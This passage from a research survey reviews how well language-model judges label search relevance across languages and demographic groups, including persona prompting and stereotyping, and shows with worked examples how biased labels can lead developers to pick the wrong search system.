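The judges scored the three weakest models too high and the three strongest too low. They scored GPT-2 base above YandexGPT, which the speakers considered by far the best. Across the 100 texts, the judges' correctness scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with the speakers' scores, too low to rule out chance. The correlation for grammar was 0.46.

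Larger models can also miss bad writing. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The models accepted incorrect sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. The best model scored 0.36 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had selected the sentences to be difficult for models, so everyday mistakes may be easier to spot. A relevance judge doesn't need to catch every grammatical error, but one that can't recognise garbled text may accept a page that speakers find hard to use.

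### Separate cut-offs for each language

A simple remedy is to raise the cut-off in languages that a judge scores generously:

offset(language) = average score in the language − average score in all languages

cut-off(language) = general cut-off + offset(language)

In the example with four queries, raising language B's cut-off from 3 to 3.5 makes the judge accept three of the eight passages, as it does in language A. Zhou and colleagues tried the same correction on the reward models. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

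| Type of request | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder conversation | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

Part of the gap remained because moving a cut-off doesn't change how spread out the scores are, and they were most spread out in English and least in Persian. Some individual answers also gained or lost more than others in the same language. A separate cut-off would also do little for the Bashkir judges, because they scored weak texts too high and strong texts too low.

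The offsets are valid only if the texts in each language are equally good. Zhou and colleagues could assume this because they used translations of the same answers. A search company that calculated offsets from its ordinary results could hide real differences in quality. If its Hindi results were worse than its Italian ones, the correction would raise the Hindi scores.

Separate cut-offs also require a system to identify the language of each text correctly. This is harder for languages with little data and for texts that mix languages, and a system that makes a mistake applies the wrong cut-off.

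### Relevance labels in Tetun and Portuguese

Tests of relevance labels usually cover one language at a time, so they can compare a judge with local assessors but can't show how its scores would change if the same documents were in another language. Microsoft's test with translated advertisements did use more than one language, but it compared the judge's labels for the translations with its labels for the English versions, not with labels from native speakers.

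*Exploring Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Tetun* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2024) reports an early test in a language with very little text online. More than 923,000 people in Timor-Leste speak Tetun, but the web had fewer than 45,000 Tetun documents. Five students, all native speakers, wrote 61 queries based on a news site's search logs and graded 6,100 query-document pairs from 0 to 3. Three models, given one example of each grade, then graded the same pairs.

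Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.26 with the students, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo each had 0.25. Agreement between the students was 0.42. The models did about equally well as judges, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated Tetun into English much better than Llama 3 in a test on five documents.

De Jesus and Nunes conclude that models agree with people about as well in Tetun as in languages with plenty of data, citing the kappa of 0.26 that GPT-3.5 had reached in English. But the English figure used two grades and theirs used four, and the two collections had different shares of relevant documents. Both differences affect kappa. They also don't report whether the models graded too high or too low. All three models are now well out of date.

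The Brazilian Portuguese collection *NormasTCU* shows the errors more clearly. It contains 812 pairs of a query and a legal document from Brazil's federal audit court. Up to four of the court's auditors graded each pair as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). They unanimously graded 360 pairs irrelevant and 66 relevant. The table shows how three judges graded these clear cases when the prompt asked only for a grade, along with each judge's average error on all 812 pairs.

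| Judge | Average error, in grades | Irrelevant pairs graded 0 | Relevant pairs graded 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.08 | 77% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.47 | 51% | 85% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | +0.47 | 62% | 86% |

GPT-5 mini gave some credit to about half the documents that every auditor had rejected. Sabiazinho-4, a model made for Brazilian Portuguese, gave scores that were just as high overall. Weighted kappa between a model and an auditor never exceeded 0.53, lower than between any two auditors.

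The models' tendency to grade too high may have little to do with Portuguese, because model judges often do the same in English. This tendency can also change from one Portuguese collection to another. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* tested Jev, a model that returns a decision instead of written text. On the audit court's documents, Jev graded 283 pairs higher than the auditors' combined label and 84 lower. On legislative proposals from the lower house of Brazil's Congress, it graded 1,265 pairs higher than an expert had and 1,618 lower. A company therefore can't assume that one offset for Portuguese fits every kind of document.

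Jev's weighted kappa was 0.52 on the court documents and 0.65 on the legislative proposals. It was higher on two other collections (0.68 and 0.82), but their reference labels came from language models. An expert reviewed one of these two sets of labels, but people who check existing labels may be inclined to accept them. The higher figures are therefore weaker evidence that Jev agrees with Portuguese speakers.

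### Pinterest's checks in France and Germany

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, trained its judge on about 2.6 million human labels, most of them for English queries. The judge grades each result from 1 to 5. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* describes how the company tested the judge against human labels in France and Germany before using it there. For each query, Pinterest calculated a search-quality score, with a maximum of 1, from the grades of the top 25 results, once with the judge's grades and once with human ones.

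| Market | Kendall's tau over queries | Average error | Range of the middle 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.65 | +0.005 | −0.047 to +0.059 |
| France | 0.48 | +0.021 | −0.022 to +0.079 |
| Germany | 0.47 | +0.020 | −0.021 to +0.078 |

Tau here compares the order of queries by search quality, so these values aren't comparable with those for rankings of search systems. The middle 80% of errors spanned about 0.10 in all three markets, so larger random errors by the judge probably don't explain the lower tau in France and Germany. Tau could be lower there because French and German queries differed less in quality, in which case errors of the same size would change their order more often.

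The average error is a clearer sign of a shift. Since the score is a weighted average of the grades divided by 5, an error of 0.02 equals about a tenth of a grade. On average, the judge was slightly generous in France and Germany and almost exactly right in the United States. Pinterest considered the errors small enough to use the judge in France and Germany, particularly for comparing two versions of its search, where a constant error cancels out. The company doesn't say whether its annotators were native speakers. French and German also have far more training text than most languages.

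### How often researchers check other languages

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed how researchers use model judges outside English. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned model judges of any kind, not just relevance judges. Only 49 of them also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those used a model to evaluate texts in such a setting. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed work published elsewhere and papers that named a particular language without using one of those terms.

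Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always in a language where a check was most needed. One paper built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but tested it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison with trusted labels, and three of these judged texts in languages with little data. One of the three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali texts and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities.

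The review also describes a study in which people did check the scores. Hada and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it leaned towards high scores when human assessors disagreed, most strongly in languages with less data and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. This supports the idea that at least some of the generous scores in the 23-language experiment were too high.

Many languages had no such evidence. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages they covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

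## Whose judgments a model reproduces when told nothing about the reader

A perspective gap exists when groups of readers disagree about a text and a judge's labels are closer to one group's than to another's. Most evidence on these gaps comes from ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is, because researchers have collected many such ratings along with the annotators' gender, age, race and education. Relevance collections rarely record who the assessors were.

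### Why a single correct label fails

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment that swears about religious politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive):

| Annotators | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
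| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If A counts as 0, B as 0.25 and so on up to 1 for E, both groups have a mean rating of 0.375. A judge compared with the means would look equally close to men and women, although the men chose neighbouring grades and the women used both ends of the scale. A majority vote works no better. C is the most common grade among the eight, but if researchers treat it as the correct answer, three of the four women count as wrong.

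Researchers can instead compare the judge with each group's distribution, the share of the group that chose each grade. A language model also has a distribution, because it gives every possible next token a probability. Occhipinti and colleagues took the probabilities of the five answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1.

### The earth mover's distance

A measure of the difference between two distributions should account for how far apart the grades are. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a survey question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that answers "not at all", but several common measures treat the two as equally wrong.

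They used the earth mover's distance (EMD), which pictures each distribution as piles of earth, one for each grade. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many grades it moves. For *K* grades in order,

EMD = sum over grades 1 to *K* − 1 of |judge's share at or below the grade − group's share at or below the grade|

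similarity = 1 − EMD / (*K* − 1)

A similarity of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

For the Reddit comment, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 put 7% of its probability on B, 40% on C, 52% on D and 1% on E. It had no information about the reader. These are the shares at or below each grade:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
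| Llama | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

EMD from the men = 0.00 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so similarity = 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76

EMD from the women = 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, so similarity = 1 − 1.45/4 = 0.64

The perspective gap for this comment is 0.12, but part of it arises because the women's labels are more spread out and so harder to match. A judge that put all its probability on one grade could reach a similarity of 0.875 with the men but only 0.625 with the women.

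Differences in spread can also arise when one group has more annotators than another. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons in two ways. First, they kept one random label per group for each text, so that no group's labels could be more spread out than another's. Second, they checked only whether the judge's most probable grade was the group's most common one, a measure called mode accuracy.

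### Which annotators the models matched

The full experiment used 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts, about six per text. The judgments came from 971 people in the United States, who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow requests.

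With no information about the reader, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The average gap in similarity was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 on a five-point scale equals moving 19% of the probability by one grade.

The control with one label per group removed much of the gap in base models, so that gap came mostly from differences in the number of annotators. The racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models but remained in all twelve, and in most of them it was larger when measured by mode accuracy. There is good evidence that these models' judgments were closer to those of White annotators, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

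The pattern for education varied more by task. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to annotators with a college degree. But on offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The pattern for age also varied by task, while the gaps between men and women averaged less than 0.01.

Some of the least represented groups are missing from these results. Occhipinti and colleagues left out non-binary people, Hispanic and Latino people, people who had not finished high school and people over 70, because the data contained too few of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such omissions. It tested whether models could stand in for human annotators when rating the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.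 Two of the other three narrowly failed with Latinx annotators only, and the third narrowly failed with Latinx annotators and two other groups.

### Is there a default reader?

Commercial models show a similar racial gap. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate offensiveness and politeness, then measured how far each rating was from those of individual annotators. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. Gender made no significant difference. The human ratings came from the same collection that Occhipinti and colleagues used for these two tasks, so the two studies show that the gap extends to other models, but not that it would appear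 with other annotators.

Age may matter more than race. On offensiveness, the distance between the models' ratings and an annotator's grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. On politeness, the models' ratings were also 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people without a high-school diploma, but that result rests on only 76 ratings. Demographics together explained little of the variation in distance.

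Earlier models also showed this gap. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 opinion-survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, who resembled the workers OpenAI said it had hired to give feedback. Those workers may have passed on their views, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models.

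The group a model agrees with most also depends on the question. Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, had five models label tweets as sexist or not, and all five agreed more with women than with men. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.23 with women and 0.19 with men on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that different models tended to agree more with the same groups within a dataset, but that these groups changed between datasets. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found one dataset on which different models were closest to different groups.

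So models do not always default to the same group's judgments. The gap between White and Black annotators has appeared on several tasks, but a company would have to measure it again for each new kind of label.

### Telling the judge whom to represent

An obvious remedy is to name the group. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt that gave the judge a race, gender, age or level of education, or two of these together. They then compared the judge with real annotators who fitted the profile:

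change = similarity with the profile − similarity without it

For the Reddit comment, each gender profile made Llama's answers more similar to those of that gender. When told it was a man, Llama moved most of its probability to B and C, and its similarity to the men rose from 0.76 to 0.91. When told it was a woman, it put 84% on "not offensive at all". That matched two of the four women, so its similarity to the women rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

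Across all the texts, profiles helped ten of the eleven base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, they helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average change for the instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but the effect differed between groups of annotators. Profiles brought these models slightly closer to White annotators and to men. Telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.033.

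The profiles lowered similarity most on offensiveness. The Black profile lowered it by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one grade further away. The Asian profile and the female profile each lowered it by 0.035, and the profile of a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. On intimacy, only the Black profile reliably lowered similarity (by 0.018), and on politeness no minority profile did.

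Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minorities. Education doesn't fully fit this pattern, because profiles reduced the judge's similarity to annotators with graduate degrees and increased it for those who had only finished high school. When the prompt was instead laid out as an interview, with the judge stating the profile in the first person, similarity fell for all sixteen groups, including White annotators. The harm to Black annotators therefore appeared with both wordings, but the benefit to majority groups appeared only with the first.

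Magnossão de Paula and colleagues found that profiles were just as unreliable. GPT-3.5 agreed with women less when told it was a woman. GPT-4 agreed with men more when told it was a woman (0.36) than when told it was a man (0.34).

### Evidence that profiles trigger stereotypes

If a profile made a judge imitate a group, the judge's average rating would shift by as much as the group differs from other annotators. The table compares that shift with the group's actual difference for offensiveness ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1.

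| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the instruction-tuned judges exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average annotator's, but the female profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated politeness lower than average (−0.027), but the Asian profile raised the judges' politeness ratings by 0.029.

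The loss of similarity is weaker evidence of stereotyping than these shifts, because it also depends on how the judge rates texts in general. Suppose the average annotator rates a comment 0.30, Black annotators rate it 0.35 and the judge rates it 0.40. A profile that added exactly the right amount, 0.05, would raise the judge's rating to 0.45, further from the Black annotators' rating than before.

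Something like this seems to have happened. The more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the less similar they became to people's ratings (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, where judges averaged 0.38 and people 0.58, raising the ratings usually brought them closer to people's. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. The female profile's effect on offensiveness ratings is the clearest sign of a stereotype, since there was almost no real difference to reproduce.

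Adding a line to a prompt might change a model's ratings, whatever the line contains. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo profiles that gave a height, star sign, house number, hobby and favourite colour. Some of these changed the ratings more than the demographic profiles did, particularly for offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't use a placebo, but their Black and White profiles differ only in the race named. The resulting shifts in instruction-tuned models differ by 0.106, which the effect of merely adding a line can't explain.

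The comparison with base models suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the problem. The experiment compared eleven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Profiles improved the base models' match with every group.

Base models also spread their probability almost evenly over the five grades, so a profile might have raised their similarity just by reshaping a nearly flat distribution. But by mode accuracy, which ignores spread, the average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032. Prompt format could also account for some of the difference, because the base models received the prompt as plain text and the others received it in chat format. Instruction tuning has several stages, and the experiment doesn't show which matters.

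Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, but across all 23 models the effect of a profile had almost no correlation with model size (0.016).

### What demographics reveal about one person

A profile might fail because the model has the wrong idea of a group, or because the group's members have too little in common. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn the right idea from examples. They assembled the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, along with ratings of safety and sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular person would give. Some versions were given only the text. Others were also given the person's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that revealed nothing about the person.

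Demographics improved the predictions a little, and the number improved them much more, for people whose other labels were in the training data. When the model had not seen a person before, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Most of the earlier gain came from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. Their profiles identified them individually, so the model could learn one person's habits without learning anything about a group.

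This is compatible with real differences between groups. The difference of 0.052 for Black annotators is about a fifth of a grade on the five-point scale, whereas the four women who rated the Reddit comment differed by as much as four grades. A difference as small as a fifth of a grade can matter over thousands of labels, but it predicts very little about what one person will choose.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) had more success with demographics. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, they argue that finer-grained characteristics explain people's views better than one or two broad ones. Their method of combining these characteristics with the text predicted annotators' labels better than standard methods did. It learns from human labels, so it still requires annotators from each group.

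### How far this carries over to relevance

Researchers can use the similarity score for relevance judgments with little change. On a scale from 0 to 3, *K* − 1 is 3. If a model's token probabilities aren't available, they can run the model many times on each document and count how often it gives each grade.

The results are harder to transfer. An offensiveness rating records the annotator's own reaction, while a relevance judgment is about whether a document meets a need that is often someone else's. An assessor's race probably doesn't affect their judgment of whether a passage answers "do goldfish grow", but it could for "best shampoo for dry hair", because people with different types of hair need different products. The effect of profiles also varied across the three tasks, with the most harm on offensiveness and little on politeness, so these results don't predict how profiles would affect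 relevance labels.

Judging relevance may be more like applying a standard to a case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what counts as reasonable in law. Strong differences between demographic groups were rare on single questions, but when the researchers combined the questions and the models, small differences in alignment appeared on all four demographic characteristics they examined. If relevance judgments follow the same pattern, a test with a few dozen queries could easily miss a perspective gap.

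Stereotyping is the result most likely to carry over to relevance labels, because it has already appeared in them. In Microsoft's advertising test, the judges linked men with engineering and women with nursing. A judge told that the searcher is a woman might make the same mistake even when the query doesn't mention gender.

Telling a judge that the person searching for "chickenpox rash" is a physician gives it useful information about what that person needs. A judge can usually infer much less from race or gender, so describing the need itself is safer than giving a demographic profile. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives relevance judges roles such as domain expert instead of demographic profiles, and describes the effects of demographic profiles as often inconsistent.

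### Relevance labels from known assessors

In *Augmented Test Collections*, Hasler, Halvey and Villa (2015) proposed attaching anonymous details about the assessor to every relevance label, including age, gender, education, expertise and confidence. They noted that test collections lacked this information, although studies had shown that some of these factors affect judgments.

Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2012), in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, paid 263 online workers to judge the relevance of pages from digitised books for 21 search topics, and compared their labels with those of participants in a book-search contest. Workers' location had the strongest link to agreement with the contest labels, and workers in Asia agreed least. Education had no significant link. Women agreed more than men in the better-paid version of the task, which also had stricter quality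 checks, but men agreed more in the other version.

Kazai and colleagues treated every departure from the contest labels as an error. They suggest that some of the Asian workers lacked the necessary English or were careless, and both are plausible. But the design can't distinguish such mistakes from a different, equally valid interpretation of the topics. If the contest participants shared an American or European interpretation, workers with a different one would have looked inaccurate.

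Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, asked whether women and men respond differently to gender stereotypes in search results. For queries such as "how to build muscles", assessors graded versions of a document that referred to women or to men. The assessor's gender did not significantly change the stereotype's effect. However, this part of the study had only two queries, with ten women and ten men for each task, and grades varied so much that it would usually have missed even a half-grade difference between women and men.

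Neither experiment included a language model, and no published study appears to have measured a model's perspective gap between demographic groups on relevance labels. Kazai and colleagues' data would be of limited use for this measurement, because only three workers judged each page in each version of the task. To compare distributions, researchers would need several assessors from each group to judge the same documents.

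## How a biased judge can pick the wrong search system

Developers usually average thousands of relevance labels into one score for each search system, then release the system with the highest score. Many label errors cancel out in the average, but others favour one system over another and can put the wrong one first.

### How label errors reach a system's score

The simplest score is the share of a system's results that are relevant. The judge raises this share both by accepting relevant documents and by wrongly accepting irrelevant ones:

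measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a system whose results are 60% relevant scores 52%, and one whose results are 50% relevant scores 45%. Both scores are too low, but the better system still wins. Subtracting one system's score from the other's gives

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

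If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems' results, the difference between their scores shrinks, but the better system still scores higher as long as the judge does better than guessing. Suppose instead that the better system returns more dialect documents and the judge often rejects them, so the judge's sensitivity on that system's results is only 60%. The better system then scores 40%, lower than the other system.

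The effect can be larger with nDCG because it scores each system against the best possible ranking, which also depends on the judge's labels. Suppose a query has two documents that both deserve the top grade of 3, one in Standard American English and one in dialect, but the judge wrongly gives the dialect document a 0. System A ranks the standard document first and an irrelevant one second. System B ranks the dialect document first and the standard one second.

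| | nDCG with correct labels | nDCG with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| System B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Because the judge's best possible list no longer contains the dialect document, the system that failed to find it gets a perfect score.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Scattered errors do less damage because they help and hurt every system about equally. Parry and colleagues' assessors, for example, often disagreed about individual passages, but the ranking of systems stayed much the same. An older collection of news articles gave a similar result, with a tau of 0.89.

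Even this disagreement affected some systems more than others. Many keyword-matching systems kept the same rank, while the ranks of systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, changed most. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly in the ranking.

*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) examined what happens when some assessors make large, systematic errors. Average scores changed little, but the ranking of systems could change considerably.

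Pinterest relies on a language model judge to compare versions of its search, but *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* reports that the company still uses human labels to test changes to its ranking model. A new ranking model might return different kinds of results, and then the judge's errors would no longer cancel out in the comparison.

More labels do not remove systematic errors either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five recent models as judges on 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They ranked nine chatbots by the human votes and by each judge's verdicts. For the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite, they also measured how many verdicts a judge needed to pick that favourite at least 95% of the time.

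| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs on which it failed with up to 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

On 22 pairs, Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to reach the voters' conclusion, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. The two judges were faster because they were less noisy than individual voters. The other three judges often preferred the chatbot that voters didn't, or were too evenly split to pick one. That doesn't make them worse judges of quality, since voters can prefer a worse answer.

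Han and Kim also simulated judges with the same rates of agreement and ties as the real ones, but with disagreements scattered at random. For all five real judges, tau was within the range from the simulations. With only nine systems, we can't tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors are systematic.

Conversely, rankings can improve even when label errors remain. In tests on Brazilian audit-court documents, *NormasTCU* found that asking the judge for its reasons made system rankings more accurate and stable, even though the judge still graded too high.

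### A hundred queries and two systems

Overall scores mostly reflect the largest group of users. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) illustrates this with a system that is always right for one group and always wrong for another, yet is 90% accurate overall. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) warns that search tools designed to do well on average may therefore serve smaller groups badly.

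A biased judge can pick the wrong search system by underrating the one that serves minority users better. Suppose a company tests two systems on 100 queries, 90 from majority users and 10 from speakers of a minority dialect. System X is slightly better for the majority, and system Y is much better for the minority. The judge marks many of the relevant dialect documents that Y finds as irrelevant, which lowers Y's score. X finds few of these documents, so its score barely changes.

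| | Majority queries | Minority queries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, correct labels | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.570 |
| Y, correct labels | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.582 |
| X, judge's labels | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.570 |
| Y, judge's labels | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.557 |

The overall scores are weighted averages:

overall score = 0.9 × majority score + 0.1 × minority score

Y beats X by 0.012 with correct labels but loses by 0.013 with the judge's labels. The judge lowered Y's minority score by 0.25, but an error of just over 0.12 would have changed the winner. Y's overall score fell by only 0.025, which a developer might dismiss as a small error.

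The judge can pick the wrong system even if it treats both systems the same way. If it cut both systems' scores on minority queries by the same proportion, X's would fall to 0.175 and Y's to 0.35. X would still win narrowly, with an overall score of 0.5575 to Y's 0.5570. Missing relevant documents in minority queries has much the same effect as giving those queries less weight.

Separate scores for each group would help, because Y does better on the minority queries even by the judge's labels, and the developer would see that the groups need different things. But the judge's labels would shrink Y's lead on those queries from 0.30 to 0.05. If the difference between the systems has a standard deviation of 0.3 across queries, the standard error over ten queries is 0.095. The true lead is more than three standard errors, but the lead measured with the judge's labels is about half of one and would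 look like chance.

### What a high overall tau can hide

Suppose the judge swaps X and Y, the two best of 20 systems, but orders all the other pairs correctly. It picks the wrong winner even though it gets 189 of 190 pairs right and tau is 0.99. Tau weights a mistake about the two best systems the same as one about the two worst.

A large contest can hide much bigger mistakes. If the best of *n* systems falls to last place and the others stay in order,

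tau = 1 − 4/*n*

With 59 systems, tau would be 0.93, above the 0.90 that researchers often take as a sign that two rankings are equivalent.

Fifty-nine is the number of entries in the 2020 Deep Learning track, one of five tracks studied by Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They compared system rankings based on human labels with rankings based on GPT-4's labels. Besides tau, they used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives most weight to the top of the ranking:

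RBO = (1 − *p*) × sum over depths *d* of *p*^(*d* − 1) × share of systems that appear in both top-*d* lists

They set *p* to 0.7, which concentrates on the first three or four systems. In a long ranking, swapping only the best two lowers RBO from 1 to 0.7. These are their results for nDCG:

| Deep Learning track | Systems | Tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
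| 2021 | 63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2022 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The year with the highest tau had the lowest RBO. In that year, 46 of the 59 systems changed position. Across all the tracks and measures, some systems moved more than 40 places.

GPT-4's labels also made many differences between systems look more certain. Among pairs of systems with no significant difference by human labels, 54% to 94% differed significantly by GPT-4's labels. This was partly because GPT-4 had labelled many more queries, but the range was still 36% to 67% when Otero and colleagues used equal numbers of queries.

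However, GPT-4 and the human assessors labelled different queries, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if GPT-4 had judged exactly as people do. Comparing two sets of human-labelled queries would show how much. A difference that was significant only under GPT-4's labels may also be real.

These figures concern fairness to search systems and don't show whether any group of users was disadvantaged. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the rankings separately for each group's queries. Small groups may supply only a few queries, and rankings based on so few are less reliable, as UMBRELA's much lower tau on single queries showed.

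### The same questions in different users' words

Standard test collections usually contain only one wording of each query, so they can't show how well systems serve people who would word it differently. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap by having GPT-4 rewrite each of the 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks for 18 profiles. Six profiles were invented people, such as Emily the scientist and Noah the curious child. Eight were user groups, such as non-native speakers and people using voice search, and four were changes to the text, such as misspelling. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each query for each profile, and another three without a profile for comparison.

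The table gives nDCG@10 on one of these queries for the keyword-matching BM25 and for ANCE, which compares texts by meaning.

| Profile | BM25 | ANCE | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | 0.35 | What to do if antibiotics cause nausea |
| Emily the scientist | 0.00 | 0.51 | Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use |
| Noah the curious child | 0.19 | 0.10 | How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? |
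| Non-native speaker | 0.07 | 0.13 | What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick |

ANCE did far better for Emily's wording, and BM25 did better for Noah's.

Pairs of online workers checked 10% of the rewritten queries. Both workers agreed that the meaning had stayed the same for 92% of the non-native queries, 84% of the novice queries and 67% of the child queries. They also judged whether each query suited its profile better than an alternative. "Equally likely" counted as a correct answer, so two people guessing at random would both be correct 44% of the time. Both workers were correct for 100% of the voice search queries, 74% of the child queries and 62% of the non-native queries.

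Alaofi and colleagues then ran the queries on 15 search systems. Human labels were missing for 41% of the top ten results in the 2021 collection and 48% in the 2022 collection, so GPT-4o labelled them all. Where human labels existed, GPT-4o's agreement with them on a two-grade scale gave a kappa of 0.50 for 2021 and 0.46 for 2022. At first GPT-4o judged each passage against the original query, but this favoured results found with the original wording, so the researchers gave it a description of the information need instead.

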